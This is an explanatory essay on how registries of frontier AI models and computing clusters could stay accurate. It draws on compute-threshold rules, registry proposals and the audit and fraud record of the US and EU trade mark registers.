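# Keeping registries of frontier AI models and computing clusters accurate over time

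## What AI registries would record and how entries become wrong

A registry is an official list in which each entry gives facts about a thing or its owner. Land registries show who owns each plot, company registries show who is responsible for a firm, and vehicle registries link each car to a number and a keeper. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, defines registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know about a person, a firm, a piece of property or a certain kind of good before it can take part legally in a jurisdiction. She borrows the political scientist James Scott's word "legibility" for what the state gains. Tax collectors with an official map of plots and owners, for example, no longer depend on local knowledge. Registries also help courts, because anyone who wants to sue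 a company can look up the address where it accepts legal papers. If the company has moved without telling the registrar, the papers go to its old office.

Registrars seldom see the facts they record, so they rely on what owners file, and owners may forget, exaggerate or withhold information. Registries have long had this problem, and it now matters for AI because governments have begun to register the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability), and researchers have proposed registering much more.

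An AI registry could list developers, models, training runs, computing clusters (groups of AI chips networked to work on one task) or single chips. The choice affects how quickly entries go out of date. A developer's name and address may stay the same for years, but a model can change every few weeks, and chips can be resold. An entry for a training run starts as a plan, which may change, and ends as a historical record, which cannot go out of date but may have been false from the start. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues, for other reasons, that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers and not particular models. A list of developers would also be the easiest to keep accurate, but it would give a government the least information. New York's law, in force from 1 January 2027, requires large frontier developers to file statements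 of identity and ownership.

### Training compute and thresholds

Most schemes decide who must file by looking at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The European Union presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the reason for using this measure: it folds the size of a model and the number of training examples into one figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. A common rule of thumb is

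training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word-sized fragments of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and learned from about 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, which gives roughly 3.9 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, puts the figure at 3.8 × 10^25.

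Clusters need a different unit because their capacity is a speed, measured in operations per second, rather than a total. Convergence Analysis, a research group, reports that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting thresholds at 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 operations per second for a cluster. (The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025.) At its theoretical peak speed, a cluster at that threshold would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run well below their peak, so they would take longer.

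The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy gets worse over time. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given standard halves every eight or nine months. At eight months, it would halve three times in two years, and a developer could then match a 10^26 model with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations and never have to file. Developers also keep building bigger models. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 in mid-2025, and GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A registrar with a fixed threshold therefore has more entries to maintain and a growing number of capable models outside the registry. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference,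 the compute used to run a model after training.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a compute figure. Where developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from a model's scores on standard tests. For models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by a factor of 4.6 for DeepSeek-v2. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 entries high-precision and listed 22 more models that may be above the compute threshold. Anyone relying on public information would probably not notice if a developer understated its compute by half.

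### The registry proposals of 2023, 2024 and 2026

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) made the first full proposal in July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, they called for each country to register large generative models, with the threshold set just above GPT-4's capabilities. Developers would confidentially describe a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, without handing over the model or the data. Governments would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model or to buy its services. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would bring substantial penalties, including, at minimum, removal from the registry.

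The proposal does not require entries to be updated or include a procedure for checking them, though this may mean little because it is a short policy commentary. Hadfield and colleagues expect that nearly everyone who complies will mean no harm. Part of their case for registration is that they expect it to help expose the few who try to evade it. This works only if somebody can find the evaders, and a registry has no information on where to find people who never registered.

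McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among the authors, filled in much of the machinery a year later. Under their example thresholds, a developer would have to register a model that met any one of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the training data came mainly from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyber-attack, or if the model had shown that it lowers the barrier to entry there.

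The developer would file an entry before giving the public access to the model. The entry would list contact details, parameters, compute, the amount and type of training data, an outline of the model's design, and the total capacity of the clusters behind it. It would also describe security measures, the results of any tests the developer had run, and how the developer would monitor the model in use. It would omit the locations of data centres, since a leaked list could help saboteurs.

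Under the 2024 proposal, developers would confirm or correct each entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought the quarterly reports that the US Commerce Department was then proposing would be a constant burden and add little information. With gaps of a year or more, they expected entries to be out of date before the next report. Developers could group similar models into a "family" and keep a full record only for the most capable version on each measure, such as size or compute. Between the twice-yearly updates, a new version would need a complete filing if it exceeded the best existing version by 20%. Otherwise, the developer would need to file only its name.

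The wording leaves a gap if every named version resets the baseline. A developer could then double compute through four successive 19% increases (1.19^4 ≈ 2.0) without a complete filing, at least until the next half-yearly confirmation. Measuring the 20% threshold from the last complete filing would close the gap. McKernon and colleagues did foresee that developers might put every new model into one family to reduce paperwork. They propose holding all members of a family to the duties of the most capable one, so that an over-large family would add to the developer's duties.

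Checking gets less attention. Reported compute would have to fall within 10% of an independent assessment, and token counts within 5% of the true value, but the proposal doesn't specify who would make the assessment or when. The main sanction would fall on customers. Businesses would have to verify that the models they use are registered, and would face fines if they didn't. Developers who failed to comply would also pay fines, for example a percentage of annual turnover. The public could see only whether a model is registered, which would protect trade secrets but prevent customers, rivals and journalists from comparing an entry with what they know. More recent work gives checking a larger role. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's frontier AI law as an arrangement in which companies disclose their risk practices and public bodies have the power to verify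 the claims.

Hadfield's 2026 paper restates the registry idea with several additions. It ties the registration threshold to the point where government can no longer see what companies are building, which may come well before any known danger begins. It proposes penalising incompleteness as well as fraud, and suggests that customers' software could check a model's registration continually, perhaps at every request sent to the model. The registrar could then quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration, for example if one developer disclosed a dangerous capability that others had not tested for. This would work only if entries identified each model correctly and were up to date.

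### Stale, inflated, strategic and missing entries

A **stale** entry was true when the developer filed it but is now false because nobody updated it. In AI, the most likely cause is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples. Suppose a developer registers a model and three months later fine-tunes it on hacking exercises, using 1% of the original compute. The registered compute figure is still within tolerance, but the description of what the model can do is now wrong. McKernon and colleagues note that fine-tuning takes far less compute than initial training but can change a model's behaviour disproportionately, as it did when it turned a text-completion model into ChatGPT. They would also require a new filing when a model's test results jump, but they concede that reliable tests of this sort did not yet exist in 2024. In Europe, the Commission will generally presume that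 someone who modifies another company's model has changed it significantly if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, far above the 1% in the hacking example, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

An **inflated** entry overstates what exists or is in use. A company might announce a cluster of 100,000 chips and register it at that size when it has installed only 20,000 and has no firm date for the rest. An official listing could impress investors or strengthen the company's claim to scarce electricity. Inflated entries make a government's estimate of a country's computing power too high, which is as harmful as the underestimate caused by missing entries.

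A developer makes a **strategic** entry when it words, splits, times or withholds a filing to gain an advantage or escape a duty. For example, a developer whose run used 1.05 × 10^26 operations, over a threshold of 10^26, could report 9.6 × 10^25 by choosing favourable assumptions about how hard the chips were working. That figure is below the threshold and still within the 10% tolerance in the 2024 proposal. The developer could also describe a late stage of training as a separate project, although McKernon and colleagues would count retraining and fine-tuning towards the total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a cruder method, "compute structuring", in which a malicious actor divides one run among several cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting threshold. Money launderers split cash deposits in the same way. Splitting works best when each provider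 has to report only the computing it supplies, because a developer with its own duty to report would have to count the whole run.

An entry is **missing** when a model or cluster exists but the registry has no record of it. Sometimes the owner is breaking the law, but in AI the more important case may be lawful, where a company trains a model and uses it only for its own research. The 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues requires registration only at public deployment, so such a model would never have to be registered. They reasoned that earlier filings would be less reliable and that developers would have to register many experiments that never reach the public. They also accept that a model can do harm before release, through theft or loss of control during testing, and they think governments should eventually have visibility into development as well. Hadfield leaves open whether a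 business that downloads a freely available model for internal work should have to check that it is registered. Pressure to fill the gap has grown since. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models.

### When a false entry pays

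A **benefit registry** gives registrants something of value. Registering a trade mark, for example, lets its owner stop rivals from using a name, so people want entries and keep them. The typical fault in such a registry is too many entries, or entries that are too broad. A **duty registry** burdens the people in it, so its typical fault is missing or neglected entries.

A small piece of arithmetic captures the difference. In a benefit registry, let v be the value to a holder of keeping a false entry, f the fee for keeping it, q the chance that someone checks, and s the penalty if they do. The holder keeps the false entry when

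v > f + q·s.

Suppose a company holds a trade mark for shoes and hats but sells only shoes. Keeping competitors away from hats is worth $500 to it. Renewing the hat claim costs $100, the chance of a check is 2%, and failing the check costs $5,000. The expected cost of keeping the claim is 100 + 0.02 × 5,000 = $200, so the company keeps it. If the registrar checks 10% of entries, the expected cost rises to $600 and the company gives up the claim. Raising the renewal fee to $450 would have the same effect, since 450 + 100 = $550, but a small hatmaker whose genuine mark is worth $400 would drop it too. Audits target false claims more selectively, which is a large part of their appeal to trade mark offices.

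In a duty registry, let c be the cost of complying. A firm stays out, or fails to update, when

c > q·s.

Suppose registering a model costs a developer $2 million in staff time and expected losses from closer regulation, both of which McKernon and colleagues name as reasons a developer might not report. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the fine is $20 million, the expected penalty is only $1 million, so the developer does not register. If the fine is instead 1% of turnover, a company with sales of $10 billion faces an expected penalty of 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million, and registering costs less. A fixed fine that would ruin a small laboratory may be trivial for a large one, which is why the 2024 proposal prefers a percentage.

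The rule is crude because it assumes that every wrong entry results from a decision. Many entries go stale because the employee who filed them has left and nobody else remembers them, and a reminder probably helps more in those cases than a bigger fine. The rule also leaves out reputation, which well-known AI companies have reason to protect. Still, it gives a definite prediction about which remedy should work where, and that prediction can be tested against the records of older registries.

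If the prediction is right, methods that keep trade mark registries accurate may work badly in a duty registry. A fee discourages worthless trade marks by making false entries more expensive, but in a duty registry it adds to c and gives firms another reason not to register. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that New York will charge large frontier developers a share of the cost of running its scheme. That charge is unlikely to determine whether companies of that size register. Cancellation is a loss to a trade mark owner, but a firm that never wanted to be listed may welcome it. Random audits of entries can uncover stale or inflated ones but can't find a model that has no entry. To find unregistered models, a registrar needs evidence from outside the registry, such as records of chip sales, electricity use or cloud contracts.

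The rule that customers may use only registered models is meant to change these incentives by giving developers a commercial reason to register. If b is the profit a developer would lose by being unable to sell an unregistered model, the developer now stays unregistered only when c > b + q·s. For a popular commercial model, b would be much larger than the other terms. The rule leaves two gaps. A model that a company uses only internally has no customers, so b is zero. The customer's check also establishes only that an entry exists, so a developer that has registered gets b whether or not it keeps the entry up to date.

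For updates, the decision therefore depends again on whether c > q·s, with a smaller c. If an update costs $100,000 and the chance that anyone notices its absence is 0.1%, a $20 million fine has an expected cost of only $20,000. If suspension would cost the developer $500 million in sales, its expected cost at the same 0.1% is $500,000, and updating is cheaper. But the threat of suspension works only if the developer believes it, and a registrar may hesitate to cut off a model that thousands of businesses depend on because one field in an entry is six months old.

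*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach for registering AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. A standard tier would record its function, the party responsible for it, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, and would give the deployer legal protections in return. Deployers would then have a reason to register voluntarily, but they might also describe an agent as more closely supervised than it is if that earned the protections, which would make the entry inaccurate.

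## The US trade mark register: declarations of use and random audits

The US trade mark register is a benefit registry, and the office that runs it has checked random entries on and off since 2012, so there are figures for how many are wrong. The register held about 3 million registrations at the end of 2022, according to *Stronger Fraud Risk Management Could Improve the Integrity of the Trademark System* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Owners don't have to register, because American law also protects unregistered marks. But registration gives an owner a legal presumption that the mark is valid and belongs to them, and nationwide priority from the date of application.

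An applicant lists the goods or services that the mark will cover, grouped by class under a standard system of 45 classes (clothing is Class 25). For each class, the applicant normally sends the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) one "specimen", a sample of the mark in use, such as a photograph of a label on a shirt or a web page where people can buy the shirt. The applicant chooses which item the specimen shows, so somebody who lists twenty kinds of clothing has to prove use on only one. Those who apply under either of two treaties, the Madrid Protocol and the Paris Convention, can register without a specimen if they declare a genuine intention to use the mark.

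Between the fifth and sixth years after registration, the owner must file a sworn declaration that the mark is in use for all the goods and services still listed, again with one specimen per class. The owner must file again between the ninth and tenth years, and then every ten years. Late filers get six more months for an extra fee, according to USPTO's *Post Registration Audit Program*, and a wilful false statement can bring a fine or imprisonment. If the owner files nothing, USPTO cancels the registration.

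False entries cost other businesses money. A firm choosing a name searches the register first, and if it finds a similar mark it may pay for an investigation, go to court or pick another name. That spending is wasted if the mark isn't in use, and USPTO gave this as its reason for acting when it published a final rule in the Federal Register (2017). Good names are also scarce. In *Fake Trademark Specimens*, New York University law professors Beebe and Fromer (2020) repeat their earlier finding that three-quarters of the time, Americans speaking English are using a word that somebody has claimed as a trade mark.

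### The 2012 pilot

In 2012 the USPTO began a project to test how far it could trust the declarations. According to notes by Tushnet (2014) in *USPTO Roundtable*, an official at a 2014 meeting traced the project to *Bose*, a court decision that had made fraud harder to establish. The USPTO randomly picked 500 registrations whose owners were filing declarations. It asked each owner for proof of use for two more goods or services in every class, and for further proof if the owner deleted those items or answered incompletely.

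All 500 owners had just sworn that their lists of goods and services were accurate, but 51% failed to prove it. In 35% of cases the owner deleted goods or services, and in the other 16% the owner failed to answer USPTO's questions and lost the whole registration. With a sample of 500, the total has a margin of error of four or five percentage points. According to Tushnet's notes, officials had expected a smaller number and were also surprised that the problem affected every type of registration.

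The types did differ, though. By June 2014, with 470 cases complete, USPTO's *Post Registration Proof of Use Pilot Status Report* (2014) gave these results:

| Basis of registration | Owner deleted goods or services | USPTO cancelled the registration |
|---|---|---|
| Use in the United States | 27% | 17% |
| Foreign registration (Paris Convention) | 56% | 7% |
| International registration (Madrid Protocol) | 61% | 18% |
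| US use and foreign registration combined | 63% | 13% |

Most countries register marks without proof of use, so foreign owners tend to file long lists of goods and services. An owner who registers through the Madrid system can follow every rule and still fail a check six years later. Requiring proof of use at registration therefore seems to help, but 44% of the owners who had supplied it also failed. Applicants supply only one specimen per class, so the register relies on their word for the rest of the list.

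The pilot can't show how many owners lied. Some entries were out of date because a company had dropped a product line. Others claimed too much from the start, and USPTO officials told GAO that filers in the United States and abroad have long overclaimed to get broader registrations. Some American filers don't understand what counts as use.

Four remedies were under discussion by 2014: a quick procedure for removing unused marks, specimens for every item on the list, a more solemn oath (perhaps with a box to tick confirming that the owner understands its seriousness), and random audits. The USPTO adopted the audits, and Congress later created the quick procedure.

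### The permanent audit

The USPTO began permanent audits in November 2017. An owner who has filed a declaration is eligible for a random audit if the registration has at least one class with four or more items, or at least two classes with two or more items each. In the USPTO's example, a registration covers purses, wallets, backpacks, luggage tags and suitcases, and the examiner might ask for proof that the owner uses the mark on wallets and luggage tags. If the owner proves both and the declaration has no other faults, the audit ends.

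If the owner can't prove use on luggage tags and deletes them, the examiner asks for proof for every remaining unproved item in that class. The owner also pays $250 for each class with a deletion, and sometimes a further $100. After a third and final letter, the owner must delete whatever remains unproved or petition the USPTO's Director. An owner who ignores the letters loses the entire registration, even if the product sells widely. Most audits take little work because the USPTO examines the full list only after a small sample has failed. An inspector of registered AI chips could work the same way.

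Under the 2017 rule, USPTO expected to audit up to about 10% of declarations. Owners had filed roughly 159,000 in the 2016 fiscal year, so 10% would have been about 16,000 audits a year. USPTO has audited about 5,000 in most years, around 3% of the 2016 volume.

GAO reports that USPTO had opened 27,009 audits by 27 June 2023. USPTO had cancelled 3,518 registrations outright, and 10,919 had lost at least one item. Because 479 registrations appear in both counts, 13,958 (52%) had been cancelled or had lost items, and some audits were still open. USPTO's *Post registration audit program statistics* lists 35,942 audits and 5,107 full cancellations by September 2025, which is only about 4,000 new audits a year since GAO's count.

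### The estimate of a million inaccurate registrations

USPTO judges the health of the register by its "deletion rate", the share of audits with a reply from the owner that end in at least one deletion. GAO multiplied the rate for the 2021 fiscal year by the number of active registrations:

0.495 × 2.8 million ≈ 1.39 million.

GAO reported that more than 1 million registrations may include falsely or inaccurately claimed goods or services. USPTO officials told GAO that they regard the audits as representative of the whole register, but the audited registrations aren't a random sample of it.

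The biggest problem is that USPTO's random audits leave out registrations for a single product, which can't fail by having one unused product among many. If all ineligible registrations were accurate, at least 72% of registrations would have to be eligible (1 ÷ 1.386) for the total to stay above a million. Some single-product marks are certainly unused, so the real break-even point is lower, but GAO gives no figure for the eligible share.

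The pilot offers a rough cross-check, because USPTO's accounts of it mention no minimum list length. About 42% of the owners who replied deleted something (35 ÷ 84). At that rate, about 1.2 million of 2.8 million registrations would have something deleted.

Other biases push the estimate in different directions. For example, GAO leaves out the roughly 13% of owners who never reply to an audit, because a missing reply doesn't prove that a mark is unused. The letter may have gone to a lawyer who has retired. If all of these owners had inaccurate entries, the share of inaccurate registrations would rise to 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.495 ≈ 56%, or nearly 1.6 million.

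Checking two items per class also misses many unused goods. If a registration lists 20 goods in one class and two are unused, an examiner who picks two at random has about an 81% chance (18/20 × 17/19) of missing both. Conversely, owners who can't find acceptable proof sometimes delete goods that they do sell.

The audit also never covers registrations less than five years old, and many of the newest entries arrived during a surge of fraudulent applications. Given all this, it is quite plausible that a million or more registrations list at least one unsupported item. That figure would include real businesses, such as a luggage company that has stopped making tags, as well as invented brands, so it should not be read as a count of fakes.

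### Whether the audit deters false claims

The overall deletion rate fell every year, which GAO reads as a sign that the register is marginally improving. Its figures by type of registration tell a more complicated story:

| Basis of registration | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in the United States | 51% | 51% | 48% | 44% |
| Madrid Protocol | 72% | 68% | 68% | 69% |
| Paris Convention | 73% | 69% | 57% | 68% |
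| All | 57% | 55% | 52% | 49.5% |

Part of the fall comes from a change in who replied. Owners with use-based registrations, who delete less, made up 72% of the replies in 2018 and 79% in 2021. If each group had kept its 2018 rate, this change would still have lowered the overall rate by about 1.5 points. Most of the other 6 or so points of the 7.6-point fall came from use-based owners, whose rate fell from 51% to 44%. With thousands of cases, that drop is too large to be chance.

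Deterrence is one possible explanation. Several trade mark lawyers told GAO that the audit helps them persuade clients to claim only what they sell, and some found it especially useful with foreign clients. Yet the Madrid rate hardly changed after 2019. The use-based rate could also have fallen because newer registrations had shorter lists, or because owners had got better at producing evidence, real or fake.

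The financial penalty is probably too small to be a strong deterrent. The shoe company in the earlier example faced a loss of $5,000 if it failed a check. The real charge is $250 per class, so at a 3% chance of an audit the expected cost is $7.50. If a failed audit also meant $1,000 in lawyers' fees, the expected cost would still be under $40. The true chance of an audit is higher for owners with long lists, since only they are eligible, but an owner who values an unused claim even modestly would still do better to keep it. Lawyers' advice and careful owners' dislike of swearing to something false would be more likely to change behaviour.

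USPTO can't tell whether its audits have a deterrent effect. The clearest sign would be owners deleting unused goods without being asked. Officials would like to track these deletions, but their data systems don't record them. USPTO also can't reliably count the goods that audits have removed. An AI registry could track voluntary corrections fairly easily by logging each one from its first day, including in the years before any audits begin.

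In slides from March 2026, USPTO (2026) reports 902 cancelled registrations and 3,527 with deletions since the 2024 fiscal year began, and puts the deletions at 37%. The drop from the earlier 49.5% may be smaller than it looks. 3,527 is 37% of about 9,500, which is close to the total number of audits that USPTO must have opened in that time, so the 37% may include owners who never replied. If it does, the comparable figure from GAO's data is 40% (10,919 ÷ 27,009), and the improvement is small. USPTO has also added "directed" audits of registrations that look suspicious, for example because a photograph seems altered. These registrations should fail more often, which makes the later rates harder to compare with the earlier ones.

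### Faked specimens and subsidised filings

An audit works only if the evidence is genuine. Beebe and Fromer examined a random sample of 365 of the 6,752 new applications that came from China in 2017, claimed existing use and covered only clothing. They looked for signs of fakery, such as visible edits around the brand name, the same photograph elsewhere online under another brand, or a price in a foreign currency. They found at least one strong sign in 244 applications, or 66.9%. The applicant for BEAL sent a picture of a scarf that appeared elsewhere online with Burberry branding. Another applicant misspelt its own mark, CYCLING STARS, on the pictured product, and USPTO registered the mark anyway.

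USPTO examiners had refused 13.4% of the sample over altered images. Of the 244 suspect applications, 59.8% reached publication, when outsiders can object, and 38.9% reached registration.

The 66.9% estimate depends heavily on one warning sign, a brand name that is an unpronounceable string of letters, such as KXCFCYS. Beebe and Fromer concede that genuine sellers on Amazon use such names too. Without that sign the estimate falls to 39.7%, still about three times what USPTO caught. Both figures rest on warning signs, not proof that a product didn't exist. Beebe and Fromer also estimate that about 14% of all use-based US applications in 2017 were fraudulent, but this assumes that Chinese applications for other goods resembled those for clothing. Without the brand-name sign, the same calculation gives about 8%.

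Many of these applicants were motivated by subsidies. Some local governments in China were paying about $800 for each US registration, while an application cost less than $300. USPTO had identified 77 such schemes by 2021, according to GAO. Applications from China rose from 42 in 1985 to 51,312 in 2017, when they made up 10.5% of the total. Some of that growth came from ordinary trade, and academics also told GAO that online marketplaces encourage sellers to get US registrations.

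A subsidy of this kind makes a later audit almost useless. The applicant makes about $500 as soon as the registration comes through, and the first declaration isn't due for at least five years. By then the applicant may have no interest in the mark, and so loses nothing if it is cancelled. In the earlier rule, s is then close to zero, and a higher chance of a check makes no difference. A government that offered cheap electricity or tax relief to registered computing clusters could create the same problem, unless it could recover the money from anyone whose entry proved false.

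Applicants have responded to improved detection with more convincing fakes. USPTO explored software for analysing the images in applications, but it lost its effectiveness once applicants began altering pictures slightly or submitting pages from fake shops. USPTO's *Celebrating over 50,000 canceled goods and services* describes how filing firms now build whole websites, known as specimen farms, to supply fake evidence of use. Academics warned GAO that generative AI would make fakes more sophisticated. AI may already be increasing the number of filings. Lawyers in Law360's *AI, Bulk TM Apps Might Be Spurring Intent-To-Use Increase* link AI tools to a rise in the share of applications that are for marks not yet in use, which need no specimen when first filed.

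Fraud also takes up time that examiners need for ordinary work. The number of applications awaiting a first examination rose from 139,674 in early 2020 to 539,477 in early 2023. USPTO moved suspicious cases to a separate office so that other examiners could keep working through the rest, and accepted that some false marks would get through. GAO criticised USPTO for never saying how many it would accept. The wait for a first response had fallen to 4.45 months by the middle of the 2026 fiscal year, according to USPTO's *Reducing trademark pendency, improving processing* (2026).

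### Expungement and reexamination

Before December 2021, an outsider who wanted to remove an unused mark had to bring a case against its owner before the USPTO's Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. The Trademark Modernization Act of 2020 added two simpler procedures. **Expungement** removes goods or services from a registration if the owner has never used the mark for them. **Reexamination** removes those for which the mark was not in use by a required date, such as the application date.

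The petitioner pays $400 per class, may stay anonymous and can't withdraw the petition, as slides by USPTO (2025) explain. The petition must contain enough evidence to make a prima facie case of non-use, typically from searches of online shops and archived web pages. If USPTO accepts the petition, the petitioner has no further role and the trade mark's owner has three months to respond. USPTO's Director can also open a case without a petition.

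Outsiders used the procedures less than one might expect, given that perhaps a million registrations were inaccurate. In the first eighteen months, they filed 328 petitions and the Director opened 148 cases. The petitions and the Director's cases removed 2,615 goods and services from registrations, about three-quarters of them through the petitions. USPTO took up roughly 60% of the petitions it had decided on.

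Lawyers gave GAO several reasons for their reluctance to file petitions. It is hard to prove that a mark has never been used. If the owner seems unlikely to respond, a case before the Board can be quicker and cheaper, because the challenger wins by default. A petition also rules out a settlement in which both firms agree to use similar names. Above all, the petitioner pays for a cleaner register that benefits everybody, so lawyers file only when a registration blocks a client's plans. Small businesses mostly avoid such disputes and choose another name.

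Making the procedure very cheap doesn't seem to solve this. For $50, anyone can send USPTO evidence against a pending application in a "letter of protest". Of the 3,811 letters sent in the 2022 fiscal year, only 42 concerned non-use.

The numbers grew once USPTO began opening cases in bulk. The two procedures had removed 86,277 goods and services by March 2026 and more than 100,000 by the end of September, according to USPTO's *Celebrating 100k unused goods and services canceled from trademark registrations* (2026). The Director opened most of the cases, and most concerned specimen farms. These totals count items on lists. In the early period, each resolved case removed about ten items on average. If that still holds, 100,000 items represent some 10,000 registrations, or about 1% of GAO's million. (In Europe, where rivals have a larger part in policing the register, the balance is different.)

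### Identity checks and sanctions on filing firms

Since 2019, the USPTO has also required applicants based abroad to use a US-licensed lawyer, who could lose that licence for misconduct. Beebe told the Senate in *Responses to Questions for the Record* that fraudulent filers soon got round the rule by borrowing lawyers' credentials or finding lawyers willing to cooperate.

Identity verification, which USPTO has required of anyone filing since August 2022, has a better record. Before then, a user whose account USPTO had suspended could open another with a new email address. Hijacking of other people's accounts fell after the change. USPTO could measure this effect because it already counted reports of unauthorised changes to contact details.

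The largest removals have come from sanctions. USPTO looks for patterns across filings, such as shared payment details or the same false signature, and orders the firm responsible to explain them. If the answer is unsatisfactory, USPTO can end all of the firm's filings at once without checking whether each mark is in use. It can also suspend accounts, block credit cards and refer complicit lawyers for discipline, according to USPTO's (2025) slides on its enforcement work.

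In August 2025 the USPTO ended more than 52,000 applications and registrations linked to one foreign firm, which had misused American lawyers' credentials, faked their signatures and submitted fake specimens. That order covered about ten times as many filings as the USPTO had cancelled through audits in eight years. In the six months to May 2026, the USPTO issued 11 more orders aimed at about 10,500 filings, according to its *Fighting fraud* (2026).

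Audits and sanctions catch different errors. Sanctions can reach a network that files thousands of invented brands, because the filings contain traces that connect them. When a real company's entry lists three products it doesn't use the mark on, only a check of that entry will find the error. Sanctions can also hurt honest people. In January 2022 the USPTO sanctioned a Pakistani company over more than 5,500 filings. The company had sent its customers fake USPTO letters to scare them into paying for unnecessary services, so some of those filings presumably belonged to its victims.

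The old declaration deadline still removes many false registrations on its own. In a comment on Oppedahl's *Over 3000 trademark registrations likely soon to be stricken from the Register*, a reader counted 908 dead registrations as of 2 March among 3,358 marks named in one of the 2026 orders. In the previous 31 days, 116 had lapsed, typically because nobody had filed the required papers. Bulk filers often don't come back to swear that an invented brand is in use. But each false registration can block other businesses for six years or more before the deadline passes.

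### The burden on honest owners

USPTO estimated in 2017 that an owner would need about an hour to answer an audit, reasoning that anyone who had sworn to a list should already know which items on it were in use. But lawyers told GAO that examiners apply stricter standards in an audit than to an application, and that clients who have just paid for a renewal don't expect another legal bill. One lawyer had deleted goods that clients were selling, because the clients couldn't produce evidence in an acceptable form and didn't want to keep paying to try. Such deletions make the register less accurate, but USPTO still counts them as successes in its statistics.

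Lawyers objected on privacy grounds to sending photographs of themselves for identity checks, although USPTO also accepts a notarised paper form. Owners must give a home or business address, which generally can't be a post office box. Between February 2020 and March 2023, a fault in USPTO's systems publicly exposed some of these private addresses. An AI registry would hold more dangerous information than home addresses, which is a reason to collect only what somebody will check.

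Owners can avoid the $250 fee by deleting unused goods before they file a declaration, which USPTO lets them do for free. The fee applies only if they swear to the list first and correct it later. An AI registrar could similarly make voluntary corrections free and charge for those prompted by an auditor. During the 2017 rulemaking, commenters asked USPTO to give a discount to owners who pass an audit, and to exempt owners from audits if they send proof for every item in advance. USPTO declined both requests, although it said that full proof would make further questions less likely.

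The USPTO has also resisted requiring a specimen for every listed item. Most of the people it consulted opposed the extra work for honest filers, and examiners would have to review the additional pictures. Officials doubted that the requirement would stop dishonest filers, because someone who can fake one photograph can also fake the others.

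## The EU trade mark register: fees per class and challenges by rivals

Owners of EU trade marks do almost none of this work. The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO, known as OHIM until 2016) has registered marks for the whole Union since 1996. Applicants list goods and services under the same 45 classes as in the United States, but they send no specimen and sign no declaration that they use the mark or mean to. Every ten years they can renew the whole list by paying a fee. EU law requires owners to use their marks but leaves the checking to other businesses. *The Problem of Earlier Rights* (von Graevenitz, Graham and Myers, 2020) set out to test this arrangement.

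For the first five years after registration, nobody can challenge a mark for non-use. Owners can't add goods to a registration later, so this grace period gives them time to start selling everything they listed. After that, a rival can challenge the mark in two ways. Suppose a firm applies to register LUMO for lamps, and the owner of an older LUMO mark, which covers clothes and lamps, opposes the application. The firm can demand proof that the owner uses the older mark on lamps, and without that proof the owner can't rely on its registration for lamps. Anybody can also apply to revoke the mark for any goods the owner doesn't use it on. EUIPO can't begin either process itself.

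If the owner of an older mark fails to prove use, the register entry stays as it was unless somebody brings a separate revocation case, as von Graevenitz, Ashmead and Greenhalgh point out in *Cluttering and Non-Use of Trade Marks in Europe* (2015). LUMO would still cover lamps, and the next lamp maker would also have to ask for proof.

Few businesses apply to have unused trade marks revoked. EUIPO received 1,262 cancellation requests of all kinds in 2012, about 0.17% of its register. The UK office received about 150 revocation requests a year, less than 0.03% of its register. Von Graevenitz, Ashmead and Greenhalgh explain the low numbers with an invented case that they believe is realistic. A lawyer checking a client's new product name finds a similar mark registered for the same goods, then looks online and sees that its owner sells nothing of the kind. Revocation can take years, so most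 clients pick another name. The English judge Robin Jacob made the same point in 2000, asking who would bother with revocation "when they want to get on with their business".

### The cluttering studies of 2012 and 2015

The UK's Intellectual Property Office commissioned two studies of unused and over-broad marks on its own register and the EU's, because EU marks then also applied in the UK. In the first, *Trade Mark Cluttering* (2012), von Graevenitz, Greenhalgh and colleagues defined a cluttered register as one with so many such marks that other applicants' costs rise substantially. They called the problem systemic if it also leads later applicants to file in ways that make it worse.

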